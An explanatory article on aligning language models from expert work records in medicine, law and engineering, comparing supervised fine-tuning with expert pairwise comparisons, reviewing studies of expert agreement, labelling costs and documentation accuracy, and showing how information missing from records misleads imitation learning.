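# Aligning AI models in medicine, law and engineering from records of expert work

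## What expert records are and how a model learns from them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will rely on them, a process called alignment. The usual methods depend on people who read two answers to the same task and pick the better one. In medicine, law and engineering, the people qualified to judge are doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose time is expensive and who do not always agree. But their ordinary work already produces large numbers of records, such as years of clinical notes, contracts, and logs of nearly every change to a company's software.

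An expert record is any such document or log. It becomes a demonstration when a developer uses it in training as an example of what to do in a given situation. A record shows what an expert did, but seldom whether the expert was right, why they did it, or what they saw and never wrote down. Most of the difficulty in training on records comes from those gaps.

### Records in three professions

A doctor or nurse writes a clinical note during a visit or soon after it. Many notes record, in a fixed order, what the patient reports, what the examination and tests found, what the clinician thinks is wrong, and what should happen next. The intended reader is the next clinician, often the same person weeks later with no memory of the visit. Clinicians also write knowing that insurers read notes to decide what to pay for and that lawyers read them when a patient sues.

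A consultation transcript is a word-for-word account of the conversation, made from a recording by a typist or speech-recognition software. It keeps the doctor's questions in order and includes much that the doctor's note omits, but it leaves out anything the doctor saw or felt but did not say aloud. Sharing transcripts also raises legal difficulties. In November 2026, MedCity News' *Artificial Intelligence Coverage* listed a report on multiple lawsuits about consent and privacy where recorded patient conversations go to outside companies.

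A contract sets out what each party owes the other and who bears the loss if something goes wrong. One party's lawyers draft it, and the other's amend it until both parties will sign. Much of the wording comes from earlier contracts. Because the signed text is a compromise, it can contain clauses that neither lawyer would have chosen. A brief is an advocate's written argument to a court. It is written to support one side, so it is a fair example of how to argue for a client but a poor example of neutral legal advice.

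In a structural calculation, an engineer works out the loads on a beam, column or foundation and checks that the part can carry them with the margin the building code requires. A checking engineer and the authority that approves the building read the calculation. It includes the assumptions, the formulas and usually a ratio of load to capacity (0.8 means the load is 80% of what the part can bear), but rarely the layouts the engineer tried and dropped.

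Software engineers keep fuller records. A programmer submits a code change with a short description, a colleague comments on it and may ask for revisions, automatic tests run, and someone approves the result. They do this to add a working change to a shared program without breaking anything else. The log often keeps the earlier versions and the reviewer's objections alongside the approved version, so it is the only record described here that routinely contains work a colleague thought was not good enough.

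### How models learn from pairwise comparisons

Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has no outside check like the win or loss in a game of Go. Some mathematics and coding tasks have a rule for marking answers right or wrong, but most tasks do not, so developers have to build a score from human data.

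The common procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes two answers to the same task, and a person marks the better one, a judgment called a pairwise comparison. After collecting many comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that scores any single answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score well.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

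P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen. Answer A warns of bleeding and suggests a safer painkiller, and it scores 2. Answer B gives only the warning and scores 1. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will choose A about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the figure is 50, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

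Training reverses this calculation. Developers start with the known choices and adjust the scores until the predicted probabilities fit them. If 73 of 100 judges chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

The formula assumes that each answer has one score on one scale and that disagreement among judges is random variation around that score. A cardiologist and a family doctor may want different things from the same answer, and a single number cannot represent both views. This concern is separate from how reliable any one expert's comparisons are.

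### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, further training that makes a model more likely to produce the text in them. The developer cuts each demonstration into a situation x, such as the patient's history, and a response y, such as the plan that the doctor wrote. The model reads x and predicts the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the training loss depends on the probability of the token that the expert in fact used:

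loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the expert's token a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss, compared with 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training makes small changes to the model's internal settings to reduce the total loss.

The loss at each step depends only on the probability the model gives to the token in the record. Suppose the record shows that a doctor prescribed 500 milligrams of a drug, and treat the dose as one token. Two models each give 500 a probability of 0.7. The first puts the remaining 0.3 on 250, a weaker but harmless dose, and the second puts it on 5,000, which would poison the patient. Both have a loss of about 0.36 at that step. The formula also weights all tokens equally, so the dose counts no more than any token in the polite closing sentence.

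Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, showed that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution of responses and the model's. This measure of mismatch grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to something experts do. A model trained this way therefore spreads its probability over everything the experts did, a pattern known as mass-covering. If doctors ordered a needless scan in one in ten otherwise identical cases, the model with the lowest possible loss would also order it one time in ten.

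Another weakness is distributional shift. During training the model always continues from text that an expert wrote, but in use it continues from its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers.

### What a comparison adds

A demonstration contains one answer, which a model can infer was acceptable to someone. It does not rank the answers the expert did not write, some of which would have been just as good and some dangerous. A comparison adds a second answer and labels it as worse.

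Comparisons can also show how much worse answer B is than answer A, which clean demonstrations of A cannot, however many there are. A single comparison shows only which one the judge preferred. Estimating the size of the gap requires many judges to compare the same pair, or a reward model to pool many similar pairs, and the estimate is only as good as the Bradley-Terry assumption. If 55 of 100 judges prefer A, the gap is 0.2, and the difference may be a matter of taste. If 95 prefer A, the gap is 2.9, and B probably contains a mistake.

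Comparisons are also limited because they only rank the two answers given, and both may be bad, whereas a demonstration at least comes from someone who had to act on it.

The lack of worse answers limits what a learner can do with records alone. In their 2025 survey, Sun and van der Schaar note that a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't interact with its environment can't explore actions outside that set, which makes it hard to improve on the people whose behaviour was recorded. Language models partly avoid this problem because they can generate as many new answers as their developers like. But someone still has to judge whether those answers are good, and generating text won't reveal how a patient would have fared on a different drug.

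### The case for demonstrations

In their 2024 paper Sun and van der Schaar nonetheless argue for aligning models from demonstrations. They begin from four complaints about comparisons.

- The labels are noisy. One model usually writes both answers, so the two are often close and the choice between them is uncertain.
- The best results come from asking judges again and again as the model changes, which can cost more than a project can bear.
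- Turning choices into scores takes an assumption such as Bradley-Terry, which may be false.
- Private data often cannot go to outside judges, or to a commercial model standing in for them.

Sun and van der Schaar argue that demonstrations provide better and less noisy data than comparisons between answers. They add that training on demonstrations requires no continual comparisons and no theory of preference, and that an organisation can use private records where they are already stored. A hospital could train on the diagnoses and prescriptions in its own electronic records without showing them to anyone outside. Sun and van der Schaar also hold that supervised fine-tuning leaves some of the information in demonstrations unused. They propose inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

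The points about querying and privacy are largely logistical, and they look sound. The claim that demonstration data "always enjoys higher quality and less noise" is much bolder. It is reasonable for examples that someone wrote or picked to be exemplary, but a note that a tired doctor typed at four in the morning was not written as an example. The experiments do not settle whether the claim holds for such notes, because they use the helpful and harmless parts of a public dataset of chatbot conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, and no medical records. Later sections test whether the advantages hold for real professional records.

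### The trade in work records

The privacy argument depends on the record holder also training the model. During 2026, a market developed in which holders sell their records instead.

The largest known sale was part of the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May. Google won the auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million. The next-highest bid was $7.5 million, from the AI company Mercor, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). A judge approved the sale on November 17, as Smalley reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026). Estimates put the archive at 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, but a court filing released in November put the number of emails at about 1.9 billion, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for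 Sale* (2026).

The flight attendants' union had objected, and 121 members of Congress had warned that removing names and email addresses does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous, as Smalley reported in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (2026). The union withdrew its objection after Google accepted an independent review of the de-identified data and agreed to exclude several kinds of record, including medical data and employees' safety and disciplinary records. These terms clearly improve privacy, but safety and disciplinary files also record when an employee's work went wrong, so leaving them out gives the buyer less evidence of the work's quality.

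Smaller sales have become routine. SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups wind down, has handled more than 150 deals through its data-sales platform, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of that magazine's reporting. One founder received roughly $25,000 for his company's code. Some buyers use such archives to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks. Developers also want real work for testing. OpenAI, for example, has asked contractors to upload work from their current and past jobs, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026).

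The prices show that AI companies expect work records to help. According to the same summary, no company has published a test that compares training on them with the alternatives. Futurism's *Whale Fall* questioned whether the habits recorded in failed startups' archives are the best preparation for succeeding in business.

### Norms, defensive practice and local errors

The same doubt applies, less visibly, to the records of hospitals and firms that are doing well. The following note is invented.

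> Man, 34. Hit head on cupboard door two hours ago. Did not pass out, no vomiting, not on blood thinners. Neurological examination normal. Clean, shallow 2 cm cut to scalp, closed with glue. CT scan of head ordered. Antibiotics for seven days. Told to return at once if drowsy, vomiting or headache worse.

The questions about passing out, vomiting and blood thinners and the advice about when to come back reflect professional norms, the standards that a profession holds its members to, in writing or by custom. The scan looks like defensive practice, which is work done mainly to protect the professional from blame or liability. None of the answers pointed to a bleed, but a doctor who scans everyone is less likely to be blamed for missing one. The antibiotics are a local error, a mistake or unjustified habit common in one office, hospital, firm or region. A clean, shallow cut like this does not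 need them, but everyone in this imaginary department prescribes them out of habit.

Supervised fine-tuning on the note makes the scan and the antibiotics more likely, just as it does the questions. Even a careful reader cannot tell for certain which lines record good medicine. Perhaps the man was slow to answer, the doctor noticed, and nobody wrote it down. In that case the scan was good medicine, but the note would read the same.

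## Deciding whether expert comparisons are worth collecting

Sun and van der Schaar argue for demonstrations partly on the grounds that comparisons cost too much and have noisy labels. An organisation with a full archive has an incentive to believe both claims, since they would spare it from hiring judges. The evidence is divided, and whether the claims hold depends a good deal on what the experts have to compare.

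### Lawyers ranking drafts of known quality

The best case for comparisons comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys judge legal drafts by two methods. One was to read two drafts and pick the better, and the other was to score a single draft against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

Testing the two methods against each other requires knowing independently which draft is better, which is hard to establish in law. Yang and colleagues therefore set the intended quality of each draft in advance. They took 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or outlining a reply brief, from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, they told one language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear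 reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years in practice, then produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Each lawyer used one method per task and switched methods for the next. For every task, the researchers produced one ranking by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and another by averaging the rubric scores, then checked both against the intended ranking. The rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes. The researchers valued the lawyers' time, much of it donated, at about $48,500, based on $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for those who came through the data company Snorkel AI.

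The figure of 0.908 is for the pooled judgments of many lawyers. A single comparison favoured the intended better draft only 66.9% of the time (54.2% for rubric scores). Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels, and if 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. A developer who buys one judgment per pair gets about 67% accuracy. Two lawyers who judged the same task and the same two levels, usually in different versions, agreed 55.3% of the time. This is little better than chance, and about what we would expect from independent judges with 67% accuracy (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56).

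Using a prompt to set the quality of the drafts also limits what we can conclude from the result. The prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real associate's brief may be thorough but badly organised. All the drafts came from one model, so the lawyers were detecting how that model writes when told to write less well. That is a different task from ranking colleagues' work or looking for a wrong citation.

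Length is the more serious problem. The intended better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer draft would have matched the intended ranking far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues then regenerated the weaker draft in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the original lawyers to judge again. The excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the change affected nothing except length, about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance came from length. Some of that may be legitimate, because longer legal advice often covers more, and the regenerated drafts may have been better as well as longer. Still, a win rate below half makes it unlikely that the lawyers were mainly responding to quality.

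Experience did not help either. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice picked the draft intended to be better 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less careful or less impressed by length, or they may have disagreed with the intended order.

The rubrics' poor results may be due more to these particular lists of criteria than to the method. A better and a worse draft earned the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria.

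### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

The medical evidence looks much less favourable at first. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians chose between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or below marks a fault that matters clinically. Each choice can therefore be checked against the same clinician's scores.

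Complete data existed for 5,168 of the comparisons. Elhassan and colleagues report how often the chosen answer scored worse than the rejected one and how often it scored worse or the same. The other figures below follow by subtraction.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
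| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. They stress that in 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one. In 19.8% of votes, it scored no higher on any criterion.

Nearly all of those votes are ties, however, and a tie on a five-point scale can mean several things. Both answers may have earned +2 for harmlessness, in which case the clinician could reasonably choose the clearer one. Both may have earned −2, in which case the chosen answer is still dangerous. Or one may have been safer by less than a full point. The published rates do not separate these cases, which call for very different responses.

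Clinicians' votes rarely contradicted their own scores outright. When the two answers' harmlessness scores differed, the clinician had chosen the higher-scoring answer about 93% of the time, and when accuracy scores differed, about 97%. These figures may make the comparisons look somewhat better than they are, because the same person gave both the vote and the scores, and people who like an answer tend to give it higher scores on everything.

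Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models, though the models did not face the same questions. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on preference although 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last with 6.8%. Medical specialties chose which models to test, and models that can read images received more of the difficult image cases, such as heart tracings, where 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. A hard question puts both models in a comparison at the same disadvantage, but it still raises their failure rates. Preference rankings and failure rates could therefore disagree even if every clinician always chose the safer answer, so the vote-by-vote figures in the table are better evidence than the rankings.

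Elhassan and colleagues also tested what predicts a clinician's choice. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted it slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness, with a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551 (0 means no better than guessing). They call the first group surface features, but completeness seems to be more than that, since an answer that sends a patient home without saying when to come back is both incomplete and unsafe. A model with every feature reached only 0.731, so the two groups also overlap heavily.

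### Two different standards

The legal and medical results are compatible because the researchers judged comparisons by different standards. Yang and colleagues asked whether choices recover the intended ranking by overall quality, while Elhassan and colleagues asked whether they track safety scores. If two answers are equally safe but one explains the treatment better, a vote for the clearer answer counts as a success by the first standard but is uninformative by the second.

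Rubric scores performed badly in the legal study. This leaves some tension with the medical study, which uses similar scores as its yardstick. However, the medical scores come from a few broad questions, while the legal rubrics were task-specific lists of up to 26 items, so the legal rubrics' unreliability may not carry over to the medical scores.

In both studies, the winning answers tended to be longer. A reward model trained on such votes will probably learn to reward length, and the votes don't show whether the better of two answers was still unsafe. Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing any vote in which the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This resolves contradictions between votes and scores but leaves ties unchanged, including any between two dangerous answers. A developer who worries about harm needs a separate judgment of each answer.

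### How often experts agree

Raw agreement can mislead, because when people give one verdict much more than the others, they will often agree by chance. Researchers often correct for this by reporting kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studies physicians' grades in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of graded medical conversations. The physicians decided whether a single answer met a stated criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This rate is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because they said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would disagree only about 35% of the time.

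Experts agree most when they check facts. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on criteria such as computed values and required fields. Experts also agreed closely on engineering calculations in *EngTrace* (2025), where they marked worked solutions by AI models with a kappa of 0.966 on final answers and 0.781 on individual steps. An expert who marked the same responses twice reached a kappa of only 0.828 between the two rounds, so different experts could not have agreed much more than they did. Answers in medicine are less certain. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked single responses as correct or incorrect and agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.61.

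Experts agree less when they choose the better of two answers. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs, or about 70% agreement between any two, and kappa was 0.47. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found 71% agreement among experts, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, who compared finished work from 44 occupations. Their measure gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so experts choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56%. In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on a blind recheck of 5% of its 1,331 pairs, with annotators guided by written criteria.

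The evidence for comparisons in engineering is thinner. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), reviewers comparing two engineering options chose the one the dataset marks as better in 170 of 172 judgments. That count excludes reviewers with no clear preference, and the researchers had already discarded any question on which a panel of AI judges did not unanimously pick the marked option. The result shows that engineers agree on clear cases, but not how often they would agree in an ordinary design review.

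Experts agree least when the choice depends on values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose between clinical actions in 50 cases. Some pairs of physicians made the same choice in 82% of cases and others in 38%, with an overall kappa of 0.244.

Suppose two judges agree on 70% of pairs, every pair has a truly better answer, and each judge independently picks it with probability p. The judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so p is about 0.82. A majority of three such judges is right about 91% of the time. So if disagreement is error, someone buying labels can cut the error rate by about half, from 18% to 9%, by paying for two more opinions on each pair.

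If experts really differ in opinion, a majority vote only shows which opinion is more common. In *LegalBench2*, Guha treats much of the quality of legal work as contested in this way and proposes ranking models separately for individual attorneys.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Supplying the missing facts is therefore likely to help more than replacing the physicians, although gaps in the question explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to the individual case, and none of the features they tested predicted it well.

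### What 2,000 comparisons cost

The price depends on how long each judgment takes, and published times differ by a factor of about sixty. Lyu and colleagues paid physicians $24 an hour for 632.2 hours, which covered 21,102 individual choices and later work on scoring criteria, so a choice took at most 1.8 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average, and that an expert's first review of a piece of finished work took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. The table applies these times and rates to 2,000 judgments.

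| What the expert judges | Minutes each | Hourly rate | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short medical answers (Lyu and colleagues) | 1.8 | $24 | 60 | $1,440 |
| Legal drafts, data-company rate (Yang and colleagues) | 1.92 | $125 | 64 | $8,000 |
| Legal drafts, large-firm rate (Yang and colleagues) | 1.92 | $1,000 | 64 | $64,000 |
| Finished work, median wages (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 | $47 | 3,633 | $172,000 |
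| Finished legal work, data-company rate | 60 | $125 | 2,000 | $250,000 |
| Finished legal work, large-firm rate | 60 | $1,000 | 2,000 | $2,000,000 |

The low figures are probably too low. The legal time is a median, so it doesn't reflect how much a few slow judgments raise the total. Across both methods, the average time in the legal study was about 45% higher than the medians imply. Using three judges per pair would also triple the cost. With both corrections, the $8,000 in the second row becomes about $35,000.

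Two minutes is also very little time to compare two legal memos. The lawyers compared only three drafts per task, in all three pairings, so they did not have to reread everything each time. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer draft. Quick comparisons may therefore be a sign that the experts did not read closely. The figures from Patwardhan and colleagues, by contrast, include time spent opening spreadsheets and reference files and checking the work.

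Expert comparisons are expensive to collect for finished professional work, but probably not for short answers. They are noisy in a fairly wide range of cases, though using several judges can reduce the noise when it comes from judges' mistakes.

### When to buy comparisons

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) worked out the mathematics of a related problem, how to divide a fixed budget between comparisons and true answers. Two AI models each guess at an answer. A person charges one unit of money to say which guess is closer to the truth, and a higher price, ρ, to supply the true answer. The goal is to estimate some quantity, such as an average, as precisely as the budget allows. If true answers make up a negligible share of the data, the estimate is not guaranteed to approach the right value, however large the dataset grows. Comparisons are worth buying only if the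 information they add justifies their price.

The same considerations apply to training a language model, although it is a different problem from estimating an average. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, producing the work cost $361 on average and reviewing it cost $86, so ρ would be about 4. An organisation with an archive seems better placed, since it already has thousands of answers. But Dong and colleagues' method requires answers that have been confirmed as right, and nobody has confirmed these. The organisation should therefore pay experts to verify a sample of cases, whether or not it also collects comparisons.

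A reasonable way to decide about the rest is as follows.

1. Set aside everything that someone can check directly, such as whether a beam calculation is correct or a contract contains a required clause. Experts agree almost perfectly on such matters, so a written check does the job and comparisons add little.

2. Where the main worry is harm, pay experts to judge single answers as safe or unsafe.

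3. Run a pilot on what remains. Have the model that will be trained write 100 pairs of answers, keep the two answers in each pair close in length, and give three experts the full case file. They should judge separately, with ties allowed, while someone records the time. At $125 an hour, these 300 judgments cost $1,250 if each takes two minutes and $37,500 if each takes an hour.

4. Buy comparisons for training if the experts agree on roughly 70% of pairs or more, the budget covers the measured time, and the archive holds few rejected or corrected versions that could serve as the worse answers. The 70% line is a rule of thumb. At 60% agreement, a majority of three judges is right about 81% of the time, which is what a single judge manages at 70%.

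5. Buy a few hundred for checking only if the archive already supplies enough contrast for training, or if comparisons at training scale cost too much. With 200 pairs the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a new model that wins 60% of them has very probably improved in the experts' eyes. It is not necessarily safer.

6. Do without if agreement stays near chance after the experts have seen the full file, or if confidentiality rules out qualified judges. The same goes for choices that turn on values, where a hospital or firm would do better to decide its policy openly than to let a majority of hired judges settle it.

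## Auditing how the records were made

An organisation has to find out how far its records depart from the work they describe, whether or not it buys comparisons. To do this, it has to check a sample of records against an independent account of the same work, such as a recording or an observer's checklist. Reading the records more carefully isn't enough, because a tidy note may describe an examination that never took place.

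The check measures the share of entries that the independent account confirms and the share of events that were recorded. These rates can differ widely. If a doctor spends ten minutes with a patient and writes down only a correct blood pressure, every entry is confirmed but most of the visit is missing from the record.

### Entries with no work behind them

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) measured the first rate in two American emergency departments. Observers shadowed nine licensed physicians in specialist training through 180 patient visits. They recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the physical examination on a checklist. The physicians thought the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and learned only afterwards that the researchers were checking their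 notes.

The review of systems in an emergency note records what the doctor asked about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the heart, lungs and skin. The median note covered all 14, while the median recording supported five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examination entries that they could have verified by watching.

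One stock phrase accounts for part of the gap. In just over half of the notes, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, and the researchers counted this as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored the phrase, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%.

The table shows how often observers found no support for an examination entry, which varied with the patient's reason for the visit and the body part named in the note.

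| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, urinary and genital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose and throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

Unsupported entries were most common where they mattered least to the patient's care. When a patient came in with stomach pain, for example, the doctor nearly always examined the abdomen but usually did not look in the throat, even though the note described it.

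Billing rules are a likely cause. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began to tie payment to what the note contained, so a longer review could justify a higher bill. Record software then made long notes easy to produce, because a template can fill in a whole normal examination at a click. Fear of liability may also encourage long notes, and Berdahl and colleagues could not separate these causes. The habit seems to depend more on the physician than on the workplace, since each physician behaved much the same at both hospitals.

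The exact percentages are uncertain because the study covered only nine trainees from one programme, and most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick look or a touch. A senior physician also signed the notes and may have done examinations that the observers, who were following the trainee, did not see. But the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the physicians' favour, counting as many systems as possible from the recordings and as few as possible from the notes. Inattention would also not easily explain why one cell of the table shows 82% and another 5%.

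Entries like these do harm in two ways. If the note is the response the model learns to write, supervised fine-tuning trains it to report 14 systems after questions about five. If the note is part of the input, the model treats "throat normal" as something the doctor knew when choosing a treatment, which is sometimes untrue.

### What the notes leave out

The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* brings together studies that compared medical records with observed or recorded visits. In one of them, the records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the times a doctor gave advice about smoking and 29% of the times a doctor counselled a patient about alcohol. When no smoking or alcohol counselling took place, the records wrongly showed it at most 1% of the time.

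Records tend to include measurements, because there is a box for them, but often omit conversation. A model that learned from such records how often to advise smokers would do it about a third as often as the doctors did.

Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, found both unsupported entries and omissions in clinical notes. They filmed 49 primary care visits with 11 clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and compared the transcripts with the notes. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the transcript should have supported but did not. When the clinician raised a psychosocial matter, 92% of notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient did. Veterans Affairs pays its doctors salaries, so billing is probably a weaker motive for unsupported entries there, and Weiner and colleagues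 point to templates as a likely source.

The reviewers still rated these notes, on average, 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.6 for internal consistency. A developer who filtered an archive by how well the notes read would keep nearly all of them.

People may also write better notes when they know a camera is running. Weiner and colleagues describe an earlier study that avoided this problem by secretly recording visits to 36 physicians by actors posing as patients. Across 105 visits, the notes omitted 455 findings (about 4.3 per visit) and contained 181 false ones (about 1.7 per visit).

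In hospitals, the person who writes the note often did not make the decision. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. On these rounds, a senior surgeon talks and an intern, a doctor in the first year after medical school, takes notes. A senior clinician from outside the team marked the points that could directly affect the patient if nobody wrote them down. Of 1,230 such points, the interns recorded 67.6% correctly, left out 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%.

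Some of the contradictions are alarming. A surgeon said the urinary drain should come out because of the infection risk, but according to the note it was to stay in. A patient complained of nausea, but the note records that the patient denied it. Another note lists 600 ml of fluid from a stomach tube, when the speaker said 100. We can't tell from the film which figure was right, and the intern may have checked the chart.

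The accuracy of notes ranged from 35.5% for one intern to 88.9% for another, and time in the job made no difference. Chance probably widened that range, because half of the interns covered seven rounds or fewer. But a note's author was still one of the strongest predictors of its accuracy, which is a good reason to keep the author's identity, or at least a code for it, on every record.

Treloar and colleagues classed reasoning spoken aloud, as opposed to the final decision, as a minor point. The notes left out 40.6% of minor points. Those omissions may be sensible for patient care, but they deprive a developer of much of the evidence a model needs to learn why surgeons decide as they do.

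All these measurements come from medicine, where a visit is short enough to film from start to finish. A contract negotiation is harder to record in full because it can run for months across email, phone calls and conversations in person. The same faults could also occur in other fields. An engineer, for instance, might tick all forty boxes on an inspection form after closely checking only ten of the items.

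### Hidden information

Omissions do the most damage when they hide information the expert acted on. For example, a lawyer might accept a bad indemnity clause because the client has to close the deal by Friday, or an engineer might specify a deeper foundation after walking the site and finding soft ground. Later readers see the clause and the foundation but may find no explanation for either in the record.

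In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a model can successfully copy an expert even though the records lack information the expert used. Their example is a model that learns to drive from drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows every car's position and speed, but the drivers also reacted to the brake lights of the car in front, which the drone could not record.

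In a toy version of this example, every quantity is 0 or 1. The driver always picks the right action for the combination of position and brake light, so the reward is 1 every time. Seen from above, with the brake light out of view, the same driver seems to accelerate half the time and hold back half the time, whatever the position. A model that copies this pattern perfectly chooses between the two actions at random, so its average reward is 0.5.

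Zhang and colleagues' general result uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. Their test takes the expert's action X, the result Y and some set of recorded inputs Z, and deletes the arrows that lead out of X to remove the action's own effects. If X and Y are then independent among cases with the same Z, a model that copies how often the expert chose each action for each value of Z will do as well as the expert. If no recorded set Z passes this test, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that any way of copying will work. Zhang and colleagues also show that the diagram combined with the actual numbers in the data can sometimes provide that guarantee.

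A fact missing from the records is dangerous when it both influenced the decision and bears on the result. How ill a patient looks is one example, because doctors act on it and it predicts what happens next. By contrast, a doctor may choose between two equivalent painkillers according to what the ward has in stock, but leaving that out of the record does no harm because the patient does equally well on either. A gene variant that nobody tested for may affect the result, but the doctor did not act on it, so a model trained without it is at no disadvantage to the doctor.

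Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but 200 of them look ill, and the doctor scans exactly those. A model given only the charts learns that patients like these get a scan 20% of the time.

| Rule | Scans | Ill-looking patients scanned | Other patients scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Scan 20% at random | about 200 | about 40 | about 160 |
| Always take the commonest action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
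| Scan everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The second rule matches the doctor's scan rate but misses about 160 of the 200 patients who needed attention. It also has the lowest loss that supervised fine-tuning can reach on this decision, about 0.50 per patient (−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8), so developers could not detect the problem from the training figures. A million more charts of the same kind would not help. Developers get the third rule, which misses all 200 patients, if they set the model to give its single most probable answer, as they often do.

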